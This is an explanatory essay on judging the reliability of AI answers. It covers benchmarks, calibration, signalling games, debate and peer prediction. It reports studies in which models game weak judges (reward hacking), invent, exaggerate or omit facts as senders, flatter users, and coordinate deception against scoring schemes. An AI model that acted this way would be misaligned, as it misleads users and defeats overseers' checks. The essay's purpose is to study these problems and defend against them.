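For AI systems, published test results serve much the same purpose as credentials, and they often come from the company that sells the system. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra. One copy gave the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%, and another, saved about two hours later, gave it as 2%. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available models' performance. A receiver who needed a rate below 3% would have reached opposite conclusions from the two copies.

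Even an accurate test score may not apply to the next question. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

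The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. When they had to be right consistently across a family of questions, their average fell to 85.8%. The most consistent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that gets each of four questions right with probability 0.97, independently, gets all four right 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time.

The scores in that comparison are close to what scattered errors would produce. So if the woman confirmed an answer and then asked a slightly different question, the confirmation would probably add little to what she already knew from the model's overall accuracy. One right answer would have been strong evidence about the variations if a model's errors had all fallen in a few families, with every variation wrong, but then its score for whole families would have stayed near 97%.

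Accuracy also depended on the kind of task, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. Checking a model's answers to typed questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will read a photograph of a medicine packet. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their error rates may not match those in ordinary use.

The wording of a question can matter as well. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested small open models on 32 versions of a set of 2,365 multiple-choice science questions, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. A single version's measurement of which questions were hard for a model had a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. Some accurate models were still unstable across versions. Larger models may be more stable, but a record compiled with one style of prompt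 is weaker evidence about answers to another style.

### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

A model could make up for uneven accuracy by indicating which of its answers are doubtful. Roussos describes a source as *calibrated* if the claims it gives a probability of x turn out to be true that often. On a yes-or-no question, a receiver who believes that a source is calibrated, and knows nothing else relevant, can adopt its probabilities. Total Trust does not require calibration, since Alice's 75% was too high. Calibration is also not enough to make a source useful. A forecaster who gave a 40% chance of rain every day would be calibrated in Alice's town, but the forecasts would carry no information.

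Overstated confidence can cancel the benefit of stating confidence. The chatbot that was right 99% of the time on half of all questions and 81% on the other half gave the woman an average gain of 0.225 when its answers indicated which kind of question she had asked. If every answer came with a stated confidence of 99%, she would act on every "yes", and her average gain would be 0. To confirm the 99% figure, someone would have to check about 300 answers given with that confidence and find no errors.

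A summary of *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that leading models of early 2025 were severely miscalibrated on its 2,500 questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) places the test at the frontier of human knowledge. Those models are now old, and the designers probably made the result look worse by removing any questions that existing models could answer. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 80 right, which is perfect calibration. If the designers keep only the 20 questions it got wrong, its confidence on them will be 80% and its score will be zero. The result is a good reason to doubt a model's confidence on questions at the edge of its ability, but it does not measure how overconfident the model is on ordinary ones.

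### Judgments that have no answer key

Unlike the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, many questions on which people want expert advice, such as which of two research projects is more promising, have no known answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Because there was no answer key, it used the preferences of experienced researchers.

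Four of those researchers scored each set of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% for revised preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

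The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Coin tosses over the 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so this is weak evidence that the model does better than chance. If 60% were its true rate, its choice would carry 0.029 bits about the researchers' preference, compared with 0.222 bits for a source that matched it 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are among the best models at general agentic tasks but scored near chance here, so a strong record on those tasks is a poor reason to trust a model's judgment of research.

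A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. Both might do better with more time. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs that compared proposals written for different research questions.

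In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models to judge whether the methods in 1,099 real research proposals were sound, before anyone ran the experiments. The models showed a persistent optimism bias. This makes a model's "yes" less useful to someone deciding which projects to fund, because more of the "yes" answers will be wrong. She could correct for the bias if she knew its size, as Alice's receiver did by reading 75% as 70%.

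Measuring the bias, though, requires knowing which proposals were sound, and Ho and colleagues used labels derived from reviewers' opinions. A model that matched such labels perfectly would have shown only that it could predict what experts think of a proposal. The experts could be wrong, and often the only way to find out is to do the research.

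## What can be learned from a sender with its own aims

A record of right answers is a good guide only if the source keeps answering in the same way. A source with a stake in the receiver's decision may not, whereas a thermometer does because its readings do not depend on what anyone will do with them.

Suppose the maker of the painkiller runs the woman's chatbot and earns money whenever she takes a tablet, safe or not. The chatbot always has access to the right answer. While she ignores it, the company gains nothing from false answers, and she could record a hundred right ones. Once she relies on that record and acts on every "yes", the company earns most if the chatbot always answers "yes", so the record is no longer evidence that its answers are right. If the tablet is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the answers are then right half the time, and acting on them gives her 0.5 × 1 −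 0.5 × 9 = −4 on average.

Economists therefore look for an *equilibrium*, in which the sender chooses the best messages for its aims given how the receiver responds, and the receiver chooses the best response for hers given what those messages mean. Messages that cost nothing to send and cannot be proved are called *cheap talk*. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) notes that cheap talk conveys nothing in equilibrium if the sender wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the facts are, as with the company's "yes".

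The company could still tell her something useful about a different question. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The value to the buyer of each good, and of keeping her money, could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The seller earns the same from either good, so it has no reason to lie about which is better. Its recommendation raises both the buyer's estimate of the recommended good's value and the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

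### A sender who wants a little more than the receiver

Most advisers agree with the people they advise about some things and disagree about others. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such an adviser can convey.

In the standard version of their model, the true answer x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose x is the best dose for the woman, as a share of the maximum. The chatbot has access to x, but its maker would like her to take b more than x. If she takes dose a, she loses (a − x)² and the sender loses (a − x − b)². Her best response to any message is to take the average value of x given that message.

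The sender cannot simply report x. If she believed such reports, it would do better to report x + b, and then she would have no reason to believe them. But it may be able to tell her truthfully whether x is below or above some cutoff t:

1. After "below t", her best dose is the midpoint t/2. After "above t", it is (1 + t)/2.
2. If x is exactly t, the sender must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise it would send the wrong one for some values of x close to t.
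3. The sender's ideal dose is then t + b. Its losses are symmetric around this point, so t + b must lie halfway between her two doses: t + b = t/2 + 1/4.
4. Therefore t = 1/2 − 2b.

For b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and she takes 0.15 after "below" and 0.65 after "above". If the best dose is 0.3, the sender wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. If the best dose is 0.2, the sender wants 0.3 and prefers that she take 0.15, so it has no reason to exaggerate. Because the sender wants a higher dose than is best for her, "below" can cover a narrower range than "above". The message carries h(0.3) = 0.881 bits.

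With more than two messages, the same condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it. With three intervals, the second and third are 4b and 8b longer than the first, so 4b + 8b must be less than 1, which means b must be below 1/12. If b is 0.25 or more, even two intervals are impossible, and the receiver learns nothing from the message.

| Bias b | Messages | Cutoffs | Bits | Receiver's average loss |
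|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 2.55 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 1.53 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0 | 0.083 |

These are the most informative equilibria. There is always another in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make them informative.

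The sender does not gain from its bias. The receiver allows for the bias, so on average she takes no more than she should, and the sender's average loss is hers plus b². At b = 0.1, the sender loses 0.041 on average. It would lose only 0.01 if it could commit to reporting x exactly.

A longer conversation can help a little. Wolitzky gives an example by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, also with b = 0.1. The sender first reveals whether x is above 0.2. If it is, a public lottery gives the sender a 5/9 chance of being allowed to reveal whether x is also above 0.4. The risk of losing the lottery deters a sender with a low x from claiming a higher one, and the receiver's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

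### Claims that can be proved if they are true

The receiver can learn much more if the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gave the classic argument for this, as did Paul Milgrom in the same year.

Suppose a company has tested its painkiller, and the result could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company wants the woman's estimate of the result to be as high as possible. With cheap talk, it would always claim a 1 and she would learn nothing. Now suppose the company can show her the laboratory's report.

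1. If companies never showed their reports, she would estimate 0.5. Any company with a better result would then show its report.
2. Silence would now mean a result below 0.5, so she would estimate 0.25, and companies with results above 0.25 would show theirs.
3. The same reasoning applies at 0.25, at 0.125 and so on, until only a company with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by showing it.

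She treats silence as bad news and so learns every result, though she trusts nobody except the laboratory.

*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) lists conditions that stop this process. One is doubt about whether the sender has any evidence. If half of all companies never ran a test, those with results below about 0.41 can stay silent and be mistaken for companies that have nothing to show. Another is the cost of disclosure. If showing a report costs a company as much as a fall of 0.1 in her estimate, those with results below 0.2 stay silent. The process can also fail if the sender can prove only some of what it knows.

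This last condition matters for the woman with the forty pages of leaflets, because no single page can confirm a "yes". The company would like to prove that the painkiller is safe but cannot, so the lack of proof is not evidence that it is unsafe.

A company that reveals everything it knows can still choose what to find out. In Escudé's model, the sender decides what to investigate, and the receiver cannot see that choice. If the sender can prove news good enough to improve on the receiver's prior, it ends up revealing all it has learned, but it may have chosen to stay partly ignorant. Suppose the company designs a test that every safe painkiller passes, along with one in nine dangerous ones. If safe and dangerous painkillers are equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the woman's probability of safety to 0.9, the point at which she is willing to take the tablet. In 1,000 cases she takes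 it about 556 times, gaining 500 from the safe tablets and losing 500 from the dangerous ones. The company makes 56 more sales than it would with a perfect test, and she gains nothing overall, even though the company reports the results honestly.

### AI models with a limited budget for checking

Real senders usually mix claims that someone could check with claims that nobody can. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game of this kind for language models. The sender sees 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and writes a message about them. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only two to four checks when there are 12 facts, or three to eight when there are 24, and each check reduces its payoff. The receiver then estimates every fact. The sender wants accurate estimates of some facts and inflated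 estimates of others. Each claim it makes reduces its own payoff, and there is a penalty if a check exposes a lie.

Five models played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing. The table shows average results for the small game. A receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus what it spent on checks.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
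| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that better senders tend to be worse receivers. Five models are few for such a claim, and GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both roles. The table shows more clearly that the receivers were about equally accurate and differed mainly in how much payoff they gave up to check claims. Mahmud and colleagues later told Grok how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim. In the large game, this raised Grok's payoff by 6.5%, mostly because it gave up less to checking.

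One pair, with Grok as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver, also played under changed rules. When claims were free and the receiver could check nothing, Grok invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver saw the truth about every fact Grok mentioned, Grok largely stopped inventing but left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver was most accurate under the second rule and least accurate under the first.

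Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on receivers treating such omissions as bad news, and these models hardly did. In the small game, their estimates of omitted facts were only slightly lower than they would have been with no message. This was partly reasonable, because the sender was penalized for each claim and had no incentive to inflate every fact.

### Debate between opposed AI systems

A receiver may overlook what a sender leaves out, but a rival with the opposite aim has a reason to point it out. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each trying to persuade a weaker judge, which may be a person or another AI system. As in an interactive proof, the hope is that the debate will narrow a dispute too large for the judge to settle to a point the judge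 can check.

Debate could help the woman when the chatbot's "yes" has no short check. Suppose a second chatbot wins only if it finds a warning in the leaflets. When there is a warning, the second chatbot finds it nine times in ten and names the page, which she can read. If it finds nothing, her probability that the painkiller is safe rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, just enough for her to take the tablet. This works only if the second chatbot searches well and she can tell a relevant warning from an irrelevant one.

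Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer. Early experiments gave mixed results. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in studies from 2023 and 2024, judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The advantage was clearest when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge.

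Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

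The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages match 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 judges, and coin tosses would give at least 53 about 9% of the time. A source that is right 57.6% of the time gives only 0.017 bits to someone with an even prior. The nine-point gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. Accuracy rose to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined the judgments in a vote weighted by confidence.

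The results for AI judges varied widely. The table gives their accuracy when the researchers had not prompted them to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate could not help them much. A fairer comparison with the human judges comes from runs in which prompts gave half of the AI judges a false belief. In those runs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, though three other leading models barely changed. The paper's title therefore seems too broad.

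Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a possible reason for such differences. In their version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. Their baseline was a consultant that argued for its own solution, so no model had to defend an answer it assessed as wrong. On a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, debate improved judgments by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

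In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less itself once it had a critique to read. In the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one judge worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it suggests that debate supplements a judge's ability to check and cannot replace it.

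Debaters may also learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model approved its solutions. Approval kept rising after the share of correct solutions had started to fall, because the model was learning which wrong solutions the judge would accept. When they added a critic trained to persuade the same judge, the judge remained accurate for much longer. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the right answers.

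In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated errors.

### Doubtful assumptions about AI senders

In the cheap-talk model, the receiver knows exactly how biased the sender is. A professor in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture calls this a simplification and says that economists have also studied advisers whose bias is unknown. The bias of an AI system trained on human approval is harder to describe than a fixed preference for a higher dose. Kenton and colleagues list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that such training tends to reward by mistake.

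A chatbot that flatters its users has a bias whose direction depends on who is asking, so subtracting a constant from its answers would not correct for it. If it always agrees with the woman, its "yes" carries no information when she already thinks the painkiller is safe. Yet in the earlier example, where she was 90% sure of the answer before she asked, such agreement made her trust a source more.

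Sobel and Crawford's model also assumes that the sender understands its own aims and anticipates how the receiver will respond. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as senders in this game, telling them the value of x, their bias b and their payoff rule. The models typically reported x + b rather than an interval. Their messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as messages in the most informative equilibrium would. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

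This behaviour is good for the receiver. At b = 0.12, a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it and recover x exactly. Even one who takes the report at face value loses only 0.12² = 0.0144, compared with an average of 0.035 in equilibrium. But training that rewarded strategic play might change this behaviour. The reasoning models could already play strategically, although they did not do so unprompted. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages.

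Training can shape an AI system's answers around someone's reactions even if the system does not understand its aims. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training reinforced whatever the judge had approved, so the model learned what the judge would accept. For a chatbot, those reactions came mostly from the people and models that rated its answers during training, and the woman was not one of them. If the raters could not check answers about drug interactions, training favoured answers that looked right to them, and a wrong answer may look right to her for the same reasons.

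## Whether agreement between sources can take the place of checking

If the woman cannot judge one chatbot's answer, she can ask another the same question. Suppose both have q = 0.9 and both answer "yes". If their errors are independent, her probability that the painkiller is safe rises from 0.5 to 0.988, as before. If the second chatbot makes exactly the same errors as the first, its "yes" adds no information and the probability rises only to 0.9. She sees the same two answers in both cases, so she cannot tell from them which probability is right.

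For most pairs of sources, errors are neither independent nor always shared. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses a standard formula for how often two sources err together. If each has an error rate of e, both are wrong with probability e² + ρe(1 − e). The correlation ρ is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Same answer | Probability of "safe" after two "yes" answers | Value to the woman |
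|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 82% | 0.988 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 85.6% | 0.967 | 0.288 |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 89.2% | 0.948 | 0.216 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 96.4% | 0.915 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0.9 | 0 |

The last column is based on her earlier payoffs and equals 0.36 × (1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.4 removes 40% of the value of asking both.

Sources that share more errors also agree more often, which makes them look more reliable. Suppose a receiver notices over many questions that two chatbots agree 89.2% of the time. If she assumes that their errors are independent, she calculates that each is right 94.3% of the time and that a joint "yes" is right 99.6% of the time. If each is really right 90% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, a joint "yes" is right only 94.8% of the time.

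### Paying sources for agreement

*Peer prediction* scores reports by how well they help predict other reports, so it needs no answer key. Economists designed it for questions such as how good a restaurant is, where nobody can look up the truth and people may not bother to answer carefully. In Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004), people give their own answer and forecast everyone else's, and answers that are more common than forecast earn a reward. In the method that Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2005, people give only their own answer. The method uses each person's answer to predict someone else's, and pays according to how accurate the prediction was.

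Suppose two sources have q = 0.9, independent errors and an even prior. If one gets "yes", the other also gets "yes" with probability 0.82. The method scores each source by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the other's actual answer. If the other source is honest, an honest source scores 0.82 log₂ 0.82 + 0.18 log₂ 0.18 = −0.680 on average, and one that reverses its answer scores −2.080.

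Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but not the only one. If both sources always answer "yes" without looking at the question, each scores log₂ 0.82 = −0.286, which is better than the honest score. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) calls this a known weakness of the method, which later work has tried to fix.

Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck's framework (2019) solves this problem by paying two sources according to the mutual information between their reports over many questions. A source that always answers "yes" earns nothing because its reports do not vary.

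A source also cannot earn more by garbling its answers. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two honest answers, and let Z be what the first source reports instead of Y₁. If the source produces Z by garbling Y₁, without any other information about Y₂, then by the data processing inequality Z carries no more information about Y₂ than Y₁ does.

1. Z depends only on Y₁ and perhaps some coin tosses. Someone who already has Y₁ learns nothing more about Y₂ from Z, so Y₁ and Z together carry I(Y₁;Y₂) bits about Y₂.
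2. Z alone cannot carry more than Y₁ and Z together.
3. Therefore I(Z;Y₂) ≤ I(Y₁;Y₂).

In the example, honest answers score 1 − h(0.82) = 0.320 bits per question. If one source reverses a random tenth of its answers, the two sources agree 75.6% of the time and the score falls to 0.198 bits. If it reverses every answer, the score is still 0.320 bits, because a source that always lies is as predictable as an honest one.

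### Estimating the score from a few answers

Sources will respond to the payment they expect, so the estimate of mutual information has to be unbiased, meaning correct on average. The obvious estimate applies Shannon's formula to the observed frequencies. With two questions, it gives 1 bit if both sources change their answer between questions, and 0 otherwise. Two sources that answer by tossing separate coins would earn 0.25 bits on average. If the right answer is "yes" for only one question in a hundred, two perfect sources would earn about 0.02 bits on average, so they would earn more by tossing coins.

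Asking a larger fixed number of questions reduces this bias but cannot remove it, as *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) explains. With k questions, the probability of any particular sequence of reports is a product of k probabilities. The average payment is a sum of such products and is therefore a polynomial, which Shannon's formula is not because it contains logarithms.

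Kong proposed a measure that is a polynomial, *determinant mutual information* (DMI). Let a be the probability that both sources report "yes", d the probability that both report "no", and b and c the probabilities of the two kinds of disagreement. Then

DMI = (ad − bc)²

If the reports are independent, ad equals bc and the score is zero. Suppose a source garbles its answers, reporting "yes" with probability s when its honest answer is "yes" and with probability t when it is "no". This multiplies ad − bc by s − t, which lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot raise the square of ad − bc.

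Four yes-or-no questions are enough for an unbiased estimate:

1. Split the questions into two pairs.
2. For each pair, count the four combinations of reports and calculate ad − bc from the counts. The result is 1 if the sources agreed on "yes" once and on "no" once, −1 if they disagreed once in each direction, and 0 otherwise.
3. Multiply the two results, then multiply by 4 to put the score on a scale with a maximum average of 1.

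For the two sources with q = 0.9 and independent errors, a and d are 0.41 and b and c are 0.09, so the average score is 16 × 0.16² = 0.41. But a single score can only be 4, 0 or −4, and is 0 about 88% of the time, so a source needs many rounds before its average score reflects its effort.

Aznag and colleagues proved that no useful score of this kind works with three questions or fewer. With four or five yes-or-no questions, DMI is the only one that works, apart from rescaled versions of it. When there are more than two possible answers, DMI gives zero to a source that can never tell two of them apart, however much it knows about the rest. They also describe a score based on squared errors that avoids this problem. It needs fewer than three questions on average, but sometimes many more.

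### Asking one source repeatedly

A second source may not be necessary. Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, replaces it with repeated runs of the first:

1. Ask the source a random question and note its answer.
2. Ask the same question again until the answer recurs, and let m be the number of attempts.
3. Ask other random questions until the same answer appears, and let n be the number of attempts.
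4. Pay (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(m − 1)), where a sum is zero if its count is 1.

If an answer appears with probability p on each attempt, the corresponding sum averages −ln p. The payment therefore compares how likely the answer is for this question with how likely it is for questions in general. Suppose the source is right with probability q = 0.9, with independent errors on each attempt. The average payments for right and wrong answers then match Scarantino's measure, at 0.848 and −2.322 bits, so the overall average is the full 0.531 bits. Comparing two runs directly would give only 0.320 bits, because both runs contain errors.

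The method does not test accuracy if the source repeats its errors. A chatbot that gives the same wrong answer about a rare drug every time can still score a full bit per question. This is because Robertson measures how much the answers reveal about which question was asked, and a consistent mistake reveals as much as a correct answer.

### Tests on language models

Both of those papers are purely theoretical. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) tested a related method on free text. GPT-4o-mini wrote translations, summaries and reviews of scientific papers under about 30 different instructions, some to be faithful to the original and others to distort the content or make little effort. The same model then acted as a critic and judged whether two texts came from the same original. The score is the share of matching pairs the critic recognised, plus the share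 of mismatched pairs it rejected, minus 1.

Robertson and Koyejo reported results as the *area under the curve* (AUC), which in this test is the probability that a random pair of faithful texts scores higher than a random pair with one faithful text and one problematic one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Their score and two similar ones had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.77 on nine of the ten sets of tasks, but only 0.42 to 0.54 on the reviews. Their score averaged 0.73 over all ten sets. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.66 when it judged quality directly, even with extra material for comparison.

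The score does better than an ordinary judge but still ranks more than a quarter of the comparisons wrongly. The test also provides little evidence about honest mistakes, because one model wrote all the texts and any misreading that its faithful versions shared would have counted as agreement.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train models as well as to evaluate them. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert saw earns

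log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers made it less accurate. Training it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs then restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters restored less.

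Peer prediction also worked when the deceptive models were much stronger than the model evaluating them. When the participants were 5 to 20 times the size of an ordinary judge, the judge did worse than guessing at telling honest participants from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally improved as the gap widened. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert relies more on the answer it sees because it cannot work out the answer itself. An honest answer therefore improves its prediction more, and a deceptive one harms it more. They found the same trend with a model that training on human approval had taught to mislead people.

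These results concern honesty, and the scores were a poorer guide to correctness. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With an expert of 7 billion it was −0.16, and with a judge of that size it was 0.24. Correlations for individual answers tend to be low because an answer can only be right or wrong, but averages over whole subjects also gave mixed results. Scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), had almost no relation to it in the humanities (0.02), and fell as accuracy rose in general knowledge (−0.56). The woman's question could easily be one for which a high score is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

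### Coordination and irrelevant agreement

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, but this does not rule out gains from deceiving together. They tested this with groups of four participants. With an expert of 7 billion parameters, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With an expert of 360 million parameters, honest participants still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

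Two sources can also coordinate without knowing the answer. Suppose two chatbots answer "yes" when the painkiller's name has an even number of letters, as half of the names do, and "no" otherwise. Their answers vary from question to question and always agree, so they earn the maximum. The proof about garbling doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a source can only alter its own honest answer, while these chatbots base their answers on the spelling of the name instead.

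| Two sources | Mutual information between their answers | DMI, scaled to 1 | Share of joint "yes" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, independent errors | 0.320 bits | 0.41 | 98.8% |
| q = 0.9, correlation of 0.4 | 0.506 bits | 0.61 | 94.8% |
| q = 0.9, identical errors | 1 bit | 1 | 90% |
| Both answer by the spelling | 1 bit | 1 | 50% |
| Both always right | 1 bit | 1 | 100% |
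| Both always wrong | 1 bit | 1 | 0% |

Robertson and Koyejo tested a mild form of irrelevant agreement by adding the same superficial patterns to texts, such as a change of case at every fifth character. This raised their score by 0.03 to 0.11, though the patterns added no information. On the summaries in this test, the AUC fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for the judge. They did not test sources that fill their answers with details from the original to increase the overlap.

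Models may also agree by accident on something irrelevant. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models on multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. This preference stayed with the letters when Ali rotated the options, but it depended on one small model, so it is a minor problem compared with errors about the subject itself.

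### How far models' errors coincide

The latest measurement, by Gorbett and colleagues in November 2026, covers 15 open-weight models that judged the same claims. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models of the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and at 0.26 between models of different families. For the models' text answers, the average correlation was similar, 0.25, after adjusting for their tendency to say "yes".

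Choosing models from different families helped less than one would expect from these figures. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. The rates are close because much of the overlap comes from how often each model errs. When two models' text answers both accepted a claim, the claim was false 8% to 37% of the time on three of the datasets, and less than 3% of the time on a set of simple factual statements.

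Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key. They asked both models about each claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept the claim and its opposite, they share an error, since one of the two must be false. This proved that at least 2% to 11% of the jointly accepted claims on those three datasets were false. The woman could use the same test by asking two chatbots "is it safe?" and, in a new conversation, "is it dangerous?". But the test can't distinguish chatbots that consistently give the same wrong answer from chatbots that are both right.

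Other studies from 2026 found higher correlations. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured 0.46 among 15 current models on mostly easy questions and 0.38 on harder ones, with almost the same figures for models from different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between 15 models' errors in estimating quantities, or about 0.65 after correcting for extreme values. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.77 for three models' forecasts of 568 events, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something improbable happens.

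Correlations between pairs of models also underestimate how often larger groups all fail together. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these failures.

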